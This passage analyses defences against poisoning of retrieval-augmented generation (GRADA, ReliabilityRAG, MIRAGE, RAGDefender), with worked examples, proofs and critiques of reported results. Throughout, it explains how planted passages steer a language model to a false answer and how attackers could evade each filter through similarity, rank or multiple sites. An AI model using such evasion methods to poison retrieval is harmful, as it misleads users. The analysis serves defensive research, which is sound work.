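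GRADA retrieves more passages than the model will read, ten instead of five in the experiments, and builds a graph with a node for each passage. In the simplest version, the weight of the edge between two passages is their similarity, which can be the cosine similarity of their embeddings or a score from BM25, a standard search formula that measures word overlap and gives rare words more weight. BM25 treats one text as the query and the other as the document, so swapping them can change the score, and GRADA averages the two scores.

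Another version also penalises closeness to the question q. The weight between passages vᵢ and vⱼ becomes

wᵢⱼ = max(sim(vᵢ, vⱼ) − α [sim(vᵢ, q) + sim(vⱼ, q)], 0)

where α is 0.4. The penalty matters because two passages can be alike merely because both resemble the question.

Suppose a planted passage has a similarity of .9 to the question and .5 to a benign passage, whose own similarity to the question is .6. The weight between the two passages is .5 − .4 × 1.5 = −.1, which the formula replaces with zero, so they are not connected. If a second benign passage has a similarity of .6 to the question and .7 to the first benign passage, the weight between the two benign passages is .7 − .4 × 1.2 = .22, so they stay connected.

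The penalty also applies to unpoisoned passages. A golden passage that answers the question directly will often closely resemble the question, and may lose its edges if no other passage contains similar information.

Once the graph is ready, GRADA computes a score for each passage with a method based on PageRank, the algorithm that Google's founders designed to rank web pages by their links. All M passages start with a score of 1/M. In each round t, the new scores are

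sᵢ(t) = (1 − d)/M + d × Σⱼ [wᵢⱼ / Σₖ wⱼₖ] × sⱼ(t − 1)

The fraction in square brackets is the share of passage j's total edge weight that goes to passage i. Each passage's score spreads to its neighbours in proportion to the edge weights, so a passage scores higher if high-scoring passages have strong edges to it. The damping factor d is 0.85, so the remaining 15% of the total score is divided equally among all passages. GRADA recalculates the scores until they settle and then keeps the top five passages.

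With ten passages, a passage with no edges scores only its allowance, .15/10 = .015. If every passage has at least one edge, the average score is .1. This is how GRADA pushes a lone planted passage down the ranking.

Two planted passages are harder to push down the ranking than one. If they are connected only to each other, each passes its score to the other, and both settle at exactly .1. The strength of the edge doesn't matter, because the formula uses only relative edge weights. Both could then rank in the top five, depending on how the benign scores vary.

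Zheng and colleagues assume that planted passages are a minority, so they retrieve at least twice as many passages as the model will read. If all of the first five are planted, they reason, adding five benign ones should restore the balance. But five of each is only a tie, and the attacker may have planted more than five.

A minority of planted passages can also outrank the benign ones if the planted passages are similar enough to each other. Suppose an attacker planted four of ten passages, with a similarity of .90 between any two planted passages and .30 between planted and benign ones. If the similarity between benign passages is only .50, then without the question penalty each planted passage scores about .110 and each benign one about .094, so all four planted passages make the top five. With the averages that Zheng and colleagues report, .82 between benign passages and .35 between planted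 and benign ones, each benign passage scores about .104 and each planted one about .094. GRADA therefore depends on the benign passages being similar to each other as well as numerous.

A chart in the GRADA paper shows the similarities between passages in one retrieved set, and the five planted passages form an obvious block. Zheng and colleagues say that a clustering algorithm could find and merge the repeated passages, and they plant only one passage per question in their tests. In effect, they assume that a filter like TrustRAG's has already run. The paper acknowledges that GRADA gets weaker as the number of planted passages grows.

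### One similarity matrix and two opposite conclusions

TrustRAG and GRADA can make opposite decisions about the same passages. Here are invented cosine similarities for five passages, of which A, B and C are alike and D and E are not much like anything:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | .90 | .90 | .30 | .30 |
| B | .90 | – | .90 | .30 | .30 |
| C | .90 | .90 | – | .30 | .30 |
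| D | .30 | .30 | .30 | – | .40 |
| E | .30 | .30 | .30 | .40 | – |

The best two-way split for K-means is A, B and C in one group and D and E in the other. The group of three exceeds TrustRAG's threshold of .85. If the three passages also share enough wording to exceed the ROUGE-L threshold, the filter removes them and keeps D and E. RAGDefender would remove the same three if its estimate of N_adv were 3.

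GRADA's simplest version gives A, B and C a score of .238 each, and D and E a score of .143 each. If the model is to read three passages, GRADA keeps A, B and C, whereas TrustRAG would keep only D and E. The question penalty can widen the gap between GRADA's scores. If all five passages have a similarity of .6 to the question, the penalty removes every edge except those among A, B and C, and the scores become .20 for each of those three and .03 for D and E.

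The right choice depends on who wrote the passages:

| Passages the attacker planted | If the filter removes A, B and C | If the filter keeps A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | Only benign passages remain | Only planted passages remain |
| D | One planted and one benign passage remain | Only benign passages remain |
| D and E | Only planted passages remain | Only benign passages remain |
| None | Two of five benign passages remain | Three of five benign passages remain |

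Removing the cluster of similar passages is right if the attacker planted several passages and made them more alike than the benign ones. Keeping it is right if the attacker planted few passages, or few that resemble each other, and the benign passages support one another. Both conditions can hold at once. For example, two near-identical planted passages among ten could form a suspicious pair but have less total support than eight benign passages that are moderately alike.

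The result in the last row of the table can be harmful even though nothing is planted. A, B and C might be three copies of a report that never answers the question, with the only golden passage at D.

### ReliabilityRAG: the largest set without a contradiction

Embeddings are a poor guide to whether two passages agree, so *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) tests for disagreement directly with a natural language inference (NLI) model. The model estimates the probability that one of two texts implies the other, contradicts it, or does neither.

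ReliabilityRAG compares answers instead of whole passages. It gives the language model the question with one passage at a time and collects an answer from each. The NLI model then compares every pair of answers. If it puts the probability of a contradiction above 0.5, the filter draws an edge between the two passages. An edge in this contradiction graph means that the passages disagree, whereas an edge in GRADA's graph means that they are alike.

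An independent set is a group of nodes with no edges between them, which here means a group of passages whose answers don't contradict each other. ReliabilityRAG finds the largest such group, called a maximum independent set, and gives its passages to the language model for the final answer.

Suppose five passages for "Where is the capital of France?" lead to these answers, listed in the retriever's order:

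| Rank | Answer from the passage alone | Planted? | Contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On the Seine | no | 4 |
| 2 | In northern France | no | 4 |
| 3 | In Paris | no | 4, 5 |
| 4 | In Lyon, on the Rhône in the south-east | yes | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| 5 | In Rouen | yes | 3, 4 |

The planted passages name different cities in this example only to produce a tie. Passage 4 contradicts all the others, so it can only be in a set by itself. Passages 1, 2 and 3 are compatible. So are 1, 2 and 5, because Rouen is also on the Seine and in northern France. No four passages are all compatible, so the maximum independent sets are {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5}.

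ReliabilityRAG breaks ties by rank. It compares the sets number by number, as in alphabetical order, and picks the one that comes first. Both sets start with 1 and 2, and 3 comes before 5, so it keeps {1, 2, 3} and drops both planted passages. Shen and colleagues illustrate the method with an example that has the same two sets.

The tie-break helps only if the retriever ranks benign passages above poisoned ones. If the Rouen passage had ranked third and the Paris passage fifth, the same rule would have kept the Rouen passage. Shen and colleagues assume that high positions are harder to poison because they have web search in mind, where search engines have fought ranking manipulation for more than two decades. Kim and colleagues assume the opposite in their threat model for RAGDefender, where every planted passage outranks every benign one. For a company's document store with an ordinary embedding-based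 retriever, the RAGDefender assumption seems safer.

Like GRADA, ReliabilityRAG needs the planted passages to be a minority, and Shen and colleagues prove a guarantee for cases where that minority is small. In the matrix example, if A, B and C all named Lyon while D and E named Paris, the largest consistent set would be the three planted passages. Copies are also a problem, because three websites that reprint one false report count as three passages.

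In practice, the result depends on the majority among passages that answer the question. Suppose one benign passage names Paris, two planted passages name Lyon, and two benign passages describe Versailles and lead the model to reply that it doesn't know. If the NLI model finds no contradiction between "I don't know" and a city, the Versailles passages can be grouped with either Paris or Lyon. The Lyon set then has four passages and the Paris set has three, so the filter keeps Lyon, although the attacker planted only two of the five passages. The guarantee does not cover this case because it requires the NLI model to find a contradiction in more than 60% of comparisons between a planted passage and a benign one, and here it finds one in only two of six.

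Multi-hop questions cause the same difficulty. A passage that only names the director of *The Dark Knight* doesn't mention a university, so when the model reads it alone, the passage doesn't count for or against any answer.

The filter examines every subset of the passages, 32 for five passages and about a million for twenty, which a computer can do quickly. The language model calls take more computation. Each passage needs one call and the final answer needs another, so ten passages need 11 calls as well as 45 NLI comparisons. For bigger retrieved sets, Shen and colleagues draw smaller samples that favour the more reliable passages, and combine the results.

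### MIRAGE: a graph of sentences and a way to refuse retrieval

Comparing one short answer per passage makes less sense if the user wants a biography or an explanation several paragraphs long, because a passage may be right about a person's birthplace but wrong about the year. *MIRAGE* (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) therefore builds the graph from sentences, called claims. It takes claims from twenty retrieved passages and keeps those from the passages most similar to the question.

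MIRAGE compares only claims from different passages, and skips pairs that share few words. For the word sets T(cᵢ) and T(cⱼ) of two claims, the overlap is

overlap(cᵢ, cⱼ) = |T(cᵢ) ∩ T(cⱼ)| / min(|T(cᵢ)|, |T(cⱼ)|)

This saves many NLI comparisons, but the filter can miss a contradiction between two claims with different wording.

For each remaining pair, an NLI model supplies the probabilities of entailment (that one claim implies the other) and contradiction. MIRAGE turns them into two weights:

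support = max(0, 2 × p(entailment) − 1)

contradiction = p(contradiction)

The larger weight determines the type of edge. The formula is stricter for support than for contradiction, since an entailment probability of .5 gives a support weight of zero, while a contradiction probability of .5 gives a contradiction weight of .5. MIRAGE also searches for evidence against the top claims, and penalises any claim that the retrieved evidence mostly contradicts.

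Each claim c then gets a score:

s(c) = log(1 + n(c)) + α × trust(c) + β × r(c)

Here n(c) is the number of claims that support c, trust(c) is a rough rating of the website c came from, and r(c) is c's retrieval score divided by the highest in the set. (This α is unrelated to the one in GRADA.) Because of the logarithm, each extra supporter adds less to the score than the one before. With natural logarithms, the first supporter adds .69 and the eighth adds only .12.

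MIRAGE looks for the set of claims S with the highest value of

F(S) = sum of s(c) over the claims in S + sum of (support − contradiction) over the pairs in S

Finding the best set exactly would take too long for large graphs, so MIRAGE starts with all the claims and removes any whose removal raises F. For example, a claim might have a score of .5, a support weight of .2 from one claim in the set, and a contradiction weight of .9 with another. It contributes .5 + .2 − .9 = −.2 to F, so MIRAGE drops it. This rule is softer than ReliabilityRAG's because a well-supported claim can stay in the set despite a contradiction.

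MIRAGE then decides whether to use the retrieved text. It computes the share of remaining edges that are contradictions and counts the different websites the remaining claims come from. If the share is too high or the count too low, it discards everything and the language model answers from memory. Otherwise, the model receives a list of the remaining claims with their scores and sources.

This fallback lets MIRAGE refuse a whole set of passages, which the other filters' comparisons don't allow. RAGDefender, GRADA and ReliabilityRAG always keep some passages, even if every passage is planted. But MIRAGE can refuse a poisoned set only if the set contains contradictions or comes from too few websites.

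Eletter and colleagues expect true claims to recur across sources and false ones to contradict each other. That is plausible for ordinary misinformation, where people make different mistakes. It also fits their tests, in which a language model inserted errors into genuine passages without being steered towards a shared false answer. In the PoisonedRAG threat model, however, the attacker writes every planted passage to support the same false answer. Several planted claims that Lyon is the capital would support each other, raise each other's scores, and lower the share of contradictions. If the attacker had also published them on enough different websites, they could pass both of MIRAGE's checks.

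## What can be proved about pairwise filters

RAGDefender's equations limit what the filter can do, whatever the retrieved passages contain. Kim and colleagues don't state these limits, but they follow from the published formulas in a few steps. A more general argument shows that no filter can tell planted passages from honest ones using only the relations between pairs. ReliabilityRAG has a proved guarantee because it also assumes a maximum number of planted passages.

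### Limits on N_adv

In single-hop mode, N_adv is the size of one of two non-empty clusters, so it is at least 1 and at most n − 1. The filter therefore always removes at least one passage and keeps at least one. If the attacker planted every retrieved passage, at least one planted passage still reaches the model.

The keyword count narrows the range of N_adv to at most n/2 when it selects the smaller cluster, and to at least n/2 when it selects the larger one. If all five retrieved passages are honest but three of them share most of the top words because they cover the same subject, the count selects the larger cluster and the filter must remove at least three honest passages.

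In multi-hop mode, N_adv is at most n/2, rounded down, because a counted passage must exceed a median. It can also be 0. With two passages, for example, each passage's mean and median equal the single similarity between them. The set-wide levels equal it too, so neither passage exceeds them and the filter removes nothing.

Kim and colleagues use a different median in their talk, which removes the cap of one half. N_adv still cannot reach n, because the passages' means cannot all exceed the average of those means.

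| Mode | N_adv for n passages | N_adv for five passages |
|---|---|---|
| Single-hop, at most half of the passages full of keywords | 1 to n/2, rounded down | 1 or 2 |
| Single-hop, more than half full of keywords | n/2, rounded up, to n − 1 | 3 or 4 |
| Multi-hop, the paper's median | 0 to n/2, rounded down | 0 to 2 |
| Multi-hop, the talk's median | 0 to n − 1 | 0 to 4 |

The multi-hop estimate can be zero when the planted passages are all equally similar to one another. Suppose four of five passages are planted, with a similarity of .80 between any two of them and .50 between each of them and the honest one. Each planted passage has a median of .80, and so does the whole set. No passage is strictly above the set's median, so N_adv is 0 and all four planted passages stay. Real similarities vary a little, which usually pushes one or two passages above the median, but at most two of five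 can be above it. The paper's formula therefore leaves at least two of the four false capitals in the prompt in the quick-start example on PyPI, whatever similarities the encoder produces.

The cap is hard to reconcile with the paper's results on HotpotQA. Each question there has two golden passages, so a poison ratio of 4× means eight planted passages in a set of ten. N_adv could be at most 5, which leaves at least three planted passages and at most two golden ones. In the PoisonedRAG experiments, three planted passages among five usually misled the model, though it was an older one. Yet Kim and colleagues report an ASR of only 4% at this ratio with GPT-4o. They also say they set the number of retrieved passages to two for HotpotQA, but the formula would then always give N_adv = 0. The experiments probably used a different calculation from the one printed in the paper, perhaps the one in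 the talk.

### When the estimate is one

If N_adv is 1, the two passages in the most similar pair have the same score, so the score cannot determine which one to remove. Many sorting routines would break the tie by taking whichever passage comes first in the list. That would remove the higher-ranked passage, which is the planted one only if the attacker outranks honest authors.

In single-hop mode the problem goes further. Agglomerative clustering begins by merging the two closest passages, and passages never separate again after a merge. With three or more passages, the closest pair therefore always ends up in the same cluster. N_adv can be 1 only if the other cluster holds a single passage. Stage 2 then removes a member of the closest pair, so it always keeps the passage that the clustering set apart. (This assumes that both stages rank pairs by closeness in the same order, as they do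 with unit-length embeddings, and that no two pairs tie for closest.)

The two stages are inconsistent here. Stage 1 arrives at 1 by assuming that the attacker wrote the smaller cluster, but Stage 2 then deletes from the larger one.

In an example with five passages, one is planted and has a similarity of .40 to each of the others. The four honest passages have similarities of .60 to one another, except for one pair at .70. Clustering puts the planted passage in a cluster by itself. If no more than two passages are full of keywords, N_adv is 1 and the filter removes one of the two honest passages in the closest pair. If three or more are full of keywords, N_adv is 4. The six most similar pairs are then the six pairs of honest passages, so the filter deletes all four honest passages and gives the model only the planted one.

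This second outcome has the same structure as RAGDefender's success with the four false capitals. In both, the filter removes four similar passages and keeps the one that differs, but here the four are genuine and the attacker wrote the one that remains.

### Two worlds with the same pairs

The exchange of authors argument applies to any filter that uses only relations between pairs of passages, whether similarities, contradictions or both. Let M be the table of relations between the retrieved passages, and let K be the passages the filter keeps. Suppose the passages fall into two groups, A and B. In the first world, the attacker wrote A and honest authors wrote B. In the second, the attacker wrote B and honest authors wrote A. If M is the same in both worlds, the filter receives the same input and keeps the same K.

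A filter succeeds if it keeps at least one passage and none that the attacker planted. To succeed, K must lie entirely within B in the first world and within A in the second. No nonempty set can do both, so the filter fails in at least one world. If the filter chooses K at random, its probabilities of success in the two worlds add up to at most 1, so in at least one world it succeeds with probability at most 1/2.

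The second world can arise even though Paris really is the capital of France, because the question can change too. Suppose one user asks for the capital, and two honest passages name Paris while two planted ones name Lyon. Another user asks which French city houses Interpol's headquarters, and two honest passages correctly name Lyon while two planted ones name Paris. The texts differ, but the table of pair relations could be the same, in which case a filter that uses only this table cannot tell the two situations apart.

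If the two groups are exact mirror images, a filter that also ignores the order of the passages cannot separate them in either world. Each planted passage has an honest counterpart with the same relations, so a fixed rule has to keep both or drop both. The example on PyPI for version 0.2.0, with two passages for Paris and two for Lyon, comes close to this case. Suppose the similarity is .90 within each pair and .80 between pairs. RAGDefender estimates N_adv as 2 and then finds two equally similar pairs, but its formulas don't determine which one to pick. GRADA, without its question penalty, scores every passage .25. ReliabilityRAG finds two consistent sets tied for largest, one for each city.

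Real retrieved sets are rarely this symmetrical, but a single planted passage can closely resemble a golden one. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025), a paper on defences that act during retrieval, compares a true passage placing Mount Everest between Nepal and Tibet with a false one placing it in Spain. Their meanings are close because both are about the mountain's location. The paper says its defences may fail against such a false passage and suggests training the retriever on more passages that look relevant but aren't, which adds information from outside the retrieved set.

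For MS-MARCO, Kim and colleagues report an average similarity of .976 between planted passages and .309 between benign ones, so the two groups are far from symmetrical. They also acknowledge "the absence of formal theoretical guarantees that adversarial passages consistently form dense clusters." Averages can't provide such a guarantee because they describe existing attacks, and future attackers can choose different wording. Shen and colleagues call a similar assumption behind TrustRAG unrealistic because attackers have a strong incentive to make planted passages resemble honest ones.

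### What can break the tie

A filter can escape the two-worlds argument only with information or an assumption that rules out one of the worlds. The most common is a bound on the number of planted passages. *RAGSentinel* (2026) presents a filter based on agreement in embedding space, and its only structural assumption is that the attacker planted strictly fewer than half of the retrieved passages. If three passages name Paris and two name Lyon, the bound rules out the world in which the attacker wrote the three. If two passages name each city, the bound rules out both worlds, so it can't help the filter choose between them.

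Other evidence comes from the answering model. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) scores each passage by how much attention the model gives it while writing the answer. Attention is the internal weighting that determines how strongly each part of the prompt affects the output. Two passages with matching pair relations can have different attention scores. But an attacker can manipulate these scores too, and stealthier attacks in the same paper succeeded up to 35% of the time.

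| What breaks the tie | Filters that use it | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| The assumption that very similar passages are planted | RAGDefender, and the clustering steps of TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG | Honest passages are copies, or planted ones vary |
| A bound on the number of planted passages | GRADA, ReliabilityRAG, *RAGSentinel* | The attacker plants more than the bound allows |
| Search rank | ReliabilityRAG | Planted passages rank highly |
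| The source of a passage | MIRAGE | The attacker publishes on several trusted sites |
| The model's own knowledge | TrustRAG, SeCon-RAG, and MIRAGE when it refuses retrieval | The facts are recent or obscure |

RAGDefender's keyword count is a further tie-breaker, though a weak one.

### ReliabilityRAG's guarantee

Shen and colleagues can prove that the largest consistent set contains no planted passages if corruption is bounded. They write that without a bound, a robust and accurate defence is "fundamentally impossible".

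The proof is short if the NLI model never makes a mistake. Suppose k passages include k′ planted ones, with k′ < k/2. Honest answers never contradict each other, so the k − k′ honest passages form a consistent set. Every planted answer contradicts every honest one, so a consistent set that includes a planted passage can contain only planted passages. Such a set has at most k′ members, fewer than the honest set. With five passages and two planted, the honest set has three members and a planted set has at most two.

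The main theorem allows for mistakes. Let m = k − k′ be the number of honest passages. Let ε₁ be the highest chance that the NLI model reports a contradiction between two honest answers, and ε₂ the highest chance that it misses one between an honest and a planted answer. The conditions are

k′ ≤ k/5

ε₁ < μ / m

ε₂ < ((1 − μ)m − 1) / ((1 + δ)em)

Here μ and δ are small constants, with μ between 0 and ½ and δ between 0 and 1. If k is large enough, the chance that the largest consistent set contains a planted passage shrinks exponentially as k grows.

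The theorem holds wherever the planted passages appear in the ranked list, because rank matters only when two sets tie for largest. It also holds regardless of how the planted answers compare with each other, because the proof covers the worst case, in which they all agree.

The proof covers two ways the filter can fail. In the first, false contradictions between honest passages leave too few of them consistent with each other. Removing one passage for each false contradiction leaves a consistent set, so if there are at most μm false contradictions, at least (1 − μ)m honest passages remain. The probability of more than μm false contradictions is at most e^(−μ(m − 1)/6).

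In the second, a set at least that large includes a planted passage. Because k′ is at most a fifth of k, most of the set's members must be honest. The NLI model would have to miss the contradiction between each planted member and every honest one. With one planted passage and r honest ones, it would have to miss all r contradictions, which has a probability of at most ε₂ʳ. The limit on ε₂ makes this probability fall faster than the number of possible sets grows. If neither failure occurs, the largest consistent set contains only honest passages.

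### How much the guarantee promises in practice

The limit on ε₂ is loose enough that the NLI model can miss up to about a third of the real contradictions, depending on the constants. The limit on ε₁ is much stricter because it shrinks as the number of honest passages grows. A model that reports a false contradiction in 5% of honest pairs meets the condition only if there are nine or fewer honest passages.

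A small retrieved set makes the condition on ε₁ easier to satisfy but weakens the bound. With μ = ¼ and four planted passages out of twenty, the bound on the first kind of failure is e^(−15/24), or 54%. Twenty is about the most passages that ReliabilityRAG's exact search is meant to handle. With the same μ and a fifth of the passages planted, it takes about 91 passages to bring the bound below 5%, and the NLI model would then have to report a false contradiction in no more than 0.34% of honest pairs. Shen and colleagues report that their NLI model is about 91% accurate on an ordinary test set and 70% on a deliberately hard one. Those tests have three possible labels and longer texts, so the figures don't translate directly into ε₁ and ε₂, but a rate of 0.34% looks unachievable.

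Honest sources can also disagree, which counts towards ε₁ even if the NLI model is right. In their conference slides, Shen and colleagues list ambiguous questions and the lack of a consistent majority among the method's limitations.

For smaller sets, Shen and colleagues ran simulations instead. They generated 5,000 random contradiction graphs for each setting, with ε₁ at 5% and ε₂ at 20% or 40%, and checked whether any largest consistent set included a planted passage. This almost never happened when up to about three of ten passages, or seven of twenty, were planted. The filter may do much better than the theorem guarantees, if the simulated errors resemble real ones.

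### One planted passage among five

A small example shows how errors and rank interact. Suppose four passages are honest, one is planted, and the NLI model misses each real contradiction with 20% probability.

If the model finds no false contradictions among the four honest passages, they form a consistent set. The planted passage can join all four only if the model misses all four of its contradictions, which has a probability of .2⁴, or 0.16%. If the model misses exactly three, which has a probability of 4 × .2³ × .8, or 2.56%, the planted passage also forms a set of four with the three honest passages whose contradictions were missed. Rank then breaks the tie, always in favor of the planted passage's set if that passage is ranked first and never if it is ranked last.

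| Errors by the NLI model | Chance of keeping the planted passage if it ranks first | If it ranks last |
|---|---|---|
| Independent misses, no false contradiction | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Independent misses, one false contradiction between honest answers | 15.5% | 1.4% |
| Misses all four contradictions together or none | 20% | 20% |

One false contradiction reduces the largest honest set to three, so a set containing the planted passage can match it in size with fewer misses. This is why the theorem bounds ε₁ so tightly.

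The last row concerns the assumption that the NLI model's errors are independent, which the proof uses but the theorem doesn't state. The simulations also assume this. But if the NLI model misses a vaguely worded planted answer in one comparison, it will probably miss it in the others too. If the misses all occur together, the protection from requiring several misses in a row disappears, and so does the benefit of rank. Shen and colleagues partly answer this objection by pointing out that a targeted attack has to promote an answer different from the honest ones, so there should be a contradiction to find. The planted text therefore has to be clear enough to mislead the answering model but vague enough for the NLI model to miss the contradiction. This constrains the attacker, but it doesn't show that the errors are independent.

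The bound of one fifth is also stricter than it looks. Before building the graph in their experiments, Shen and colleagues drop any passage from which the language model answers "I don't know", so that irrelevant passages can't enlarge a consistent set. The k in the theorem should then count only passages that produced an answer. Two planted passages out of ten meet the condition if all eight honest passages produce an answer. If only three of them do, k is 5 and the theorem allows only one planted passage.

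### Where rank enters the guarantee

Rank matters more in the version for large retrieved sets, which draws T samples of passages and applies the same contradiction graph to the resulting answers. Its guarantee depends on η, the total weight of the planted passages. A sample of s passages contains no planted passage with probability (1 − η)^s.

The experiments retrieved fifty passages and gave each one 0.9 times the weight of the one ranked above it. A single planted passage in first place has a weight of about 0.10, while planted passages in all of the last 28 places have a combined weight of about 0.09. Under the guarantee, one planted passage at the top therefore counts as slightly worse than 28 at the bottom. This weighting helps only if attackers find it hard to get their passages ranked highly.

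For η = .1, two passages per sample and twenty samples, Shen and colleagues calculate a 97.86% chance of a robust answer. Each sample has a .81 probability of being clean, and they require at least half of the samples to be clean. That threshold applies to an NLI model that makes no mistakes. For an imperfect model, their theorem requires at least 80% of the samples to be clean, only slightly less than the expected 81%. By the same formula, reaching the same confidence would then take about 19,000 samples, each with its own call to the language model.

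## What the developers measured

RAGDefender has no guarantee like ReliabilityRAG's, so the evidence for it comes from experiments. Kim and colleagues report low attack success rates on all three of their question sets. But in nearly all of their tests, at least half of the passages were planted, and a filter that removes similar passages should do best under those conditions. Some of their numbers are also hard to reconcile with each other.

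### How the RAGDefender tests were built

For each Natural Questions query, Kim and colleagues started with one golden passage and four benign passages on neighbouring subjects, then added 5 to 30 planted ones. HotpotQA queries started with two golden passages and no other benign ones. The poison ratios give these sets:

| Poison ratio | Planted passages, Natural Questions | Planted passages, HotpotQA | Planted share |
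|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 5 of 10 | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| 2× | 10 of 15 | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| 4× | 20 of 25 | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| 6× | 30 of 35 | 12 of 14 | 86% |

The paper lists the retrieved set size as five for Natural Questions and MS-MARCO and two for HotpotQA. These figures probably describe the sets before the planted passages were added, because they match the numbers of benign passages and a set of five could not hold the 20 planted passages in the 4× test.

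In this design, the filter always has a golden passage to keep. A real retriever sometimes fails to find one, so accuracy in practice could be lower.

The planted passages came from three attacks: PoisonedRAG, described earlier; GARAG, which adds small typing errors to documents; and a method by Tan and others that plants misleading text written by a language model. The answering models were two sizes each of LLaMA-2 and Vicuna, both from 2023, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024. Newer models have since replaced all of them.

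Kim and colleagues count a response as correct if it contains the true answer, and as a successful attack if it contains the attacker's answer. The same response can count as both. In one of their tests without a defense, 89% of responses contained the attacker's answer and 21% contained the true answer, so at least 10% contained both.

### The main results

These are the results on Natural Questions at 4×, with the attack success rate (ASR) first and accuracy second:

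| Defence | PoisonedRAG | GARAG | Tan and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGDefender | 3% / 73% | 3% / 75% | 3% / 74% |
| RobustRAG | 84% / 18% | 55% / 11% | 54% / 18% |
| Discern-and-Answer | 31% / 25% | 30% / 25% | 28% / 24% |

RAGDefender has a large lead, but this is a hard test for the other two. RobustRAG has the language model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, so it needs most passages to be genuine, and here 80% are planted. Zhou and colleagues also tested RobustRAG on Natural Questions with Mistral Nemo. With one planted passage and five places in the retrieved set, it cut ASR from 51% to 9%. With five planted passages, it cut ASR only from 88% to 60%.

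Discern-and-Answer trains a component to recognise conflicts between passages, and works only with its own answering model, an older system called Fusion-in-Decoder. The other two defences used GPT-4o, so some of the gap in accuracy must come from the difference in answering models.

RAGDefender's 73% accuracy with GPT-4o is also hard to interpret because the model may already know many of the answers. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered 76% of their Natural Questions queries correctly with no passages. The two teams may have used different questions and prompts, but a filter that removed every golden passage might still score about 73% with this model.

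Averaged over the six answering models, with Contriever as the retriever and PoisonedRAG as the attack, RAGDefender's ASR was:

| Dataset | 1× | 2× | 4× | 6× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 10% | 8% | 6% | 5% |
| HotpotQA | 15% | 9% | 10% | 11% |
| MS-MARCO | 7% | 7% | 7% | 12% |

On Natural Questions, the attack becomes less successful as the attacker plants more passages. This fits the idea behind the filter, since a larger planted group is easier to recognise. The smallest attack in the table is the most successful on two of the three datasets.

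The averages don't show how much ASR varied between models. On HotpotQA at 1×, ASR was 4% to 5% with GPT-4o but 20% to 23% with the larger LLaMA-2 model. The filter doesn't use the answering model, so both models should have received much the same passages. Much of GPT-4o's low ASR therefore seems to come from its being better at ignoring any planted text the filter missed.

Replacing Contriever with either of two other retrievers changed the averages by at most one percentage point. The retriever could have little effect in this design, because the set includes the golden passage and all the planted ones whichever retriever is used.

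PyPI's entry for version 0.1.0 of the package lists an ASR after filtering of 12.4% for PoisonedRAG, 10.7% for GARAG and 8.3% for "Blind", the earlier name for the method by Tan and others. These figures are higher than the 3% in the paper, but it's unclear why, because the entry doesn't name the dataset, the answering model or the poison ratio. The entry for version 0.2.0 has no performance table.

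### Benign passages removed along with the planted ones

For Natural Questions at 4×, Kim and colleagues report that RAGDefender detected planted passages at a rate of 0.94 and that N_adv averaged 21.4. Each set had 20 planted passages and 5 benign ones. The filter removes exactly N_adv passages, so if the detection rate is the share of planted passages removed, then on average

planted passages removed = 0.94 × 20 = 18.8

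benign passages removed = 21.4 − 18.8 = 2.6

The filter would therefore remove about half of the benign passages and leave the model an average of 2.4 benign and 1.2 planted passages per question. The detection rate could be defined differently, perhaps as a share of questions. But even if the filter caught all 20 planted passages every time, it would have to remove 1.4 benign ones per question to reach the average of 21.4 removed passages.

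An appendix to the same paper reports a 3% false negative rate "with no false positives". Its example of a missed passage, about Berne, New York, comes from MS-MARCO, so the claim may apply only to that dataset. The claim of no false positives can't be true of Natural Questions at 4× if a false positive means a benign passage that the filter removes.

An average of 1.2 planted passages also seems too many for an ASR of 3%. Zhou and colleagues found that a single planted passage gave an ASR of 39% with GPT-4o on Natural Questions when five passages were retrieved. The most likely explanation is that RAGDefender removes every planted passage for most questions and almost none for a few. If those shares were 94% and 6%, the detection rate would still be about 0.94, but the attack could succeed on at most about 6% of questions.

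### What each stage contributes

Kim and colleagues ran each stage alone on Natural Questions at 6× to test whether both are necessary. ASR averaged 34% across the six models with Stage 1 alone, 52% with Stage 2 alone and 5% with both.

The result for Stage 2 alone is a poor measure of how well it ranks passages, because it always removed half of the retrieved set, or about 17 of 35 passages. When 30 of the 35 were planted, even a perfect ranking would have left 13 planted passages and 5 benign ones, so the model would still have received mostly planted text.

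The improvement over Stage 1 alone is more informative. Suppose the cluster that Stage 1 treats as planted contains *a* planted passages and *b* benign ones. Deleting the cluster removes *a* planted passages. The full method also removes *a* + *b* passages, but they need not be the ones in the cluster, so it can remove at most *b* more planted passages than Stage 1 does. If *b* is zero, Stage 2 cannot improve on Stage 1.

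If Stage 1 alone means deleting that cluster, the drop from 34% to 5% implies that benign passages often end up in it. Kim and colleagues report that this error is rare, at 0.54%, but they measured it at 1×. It can't be rare at 4×, where N_adv averages 21.4, and the ablation suggests that it isn't rare at 6× either. The error actually helps the filter, because benign passages in the cluster raise the count, which lets Stage 2 remove planted passages that the clustering missed.

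The choice of clustering algorithm also affects ASR. On Natural Questions at 4×, the average ASR was 6% with agglomerative clustering, 16% with K-means and 44% with DBSCAN, which groups passages in dense regions and can leave isolated ones outside every cluster. DBSCAN doesn't necessarily produce two clusters, so it's poorly suited to a rule that depends on the size of the smaller cluster.

Kim and colleagues chose the exponent p = 2 and the keyword count m = 5 by comparing ASR on Natural Questions at 6×, a condition also included in their main results. Choosing parameters on the test data tends to make results look better than they would on new questions. The effect is probably small here, because no other value they tried for either parameter raised the average ASR above 8%.

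### The HotpotQA results and the limit on N_adv

The printed multi-hop formula can mark at most half of the retrieved passages as planted. On HotpotQA at 6×, where 12 of the 14 passages are planted, the filter could therefore remove at most 7. The model would still receive at least 5 planted passages and at most 2 golden ones, yet Kim and colleagues report an attack success rate of 6% with GPT-4o.

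The developers' test of Stage 2 alone is a useful comparison because it also removed half of the set at 6×. In that test, at least 72% of the remaining passages were planted, and GPT-4o's ASR was 36%. On HotpotQA, by the formula, at least 71% of the remaining passages would be planted, but the reported ASR is a sixth as high. The difference in datasets seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

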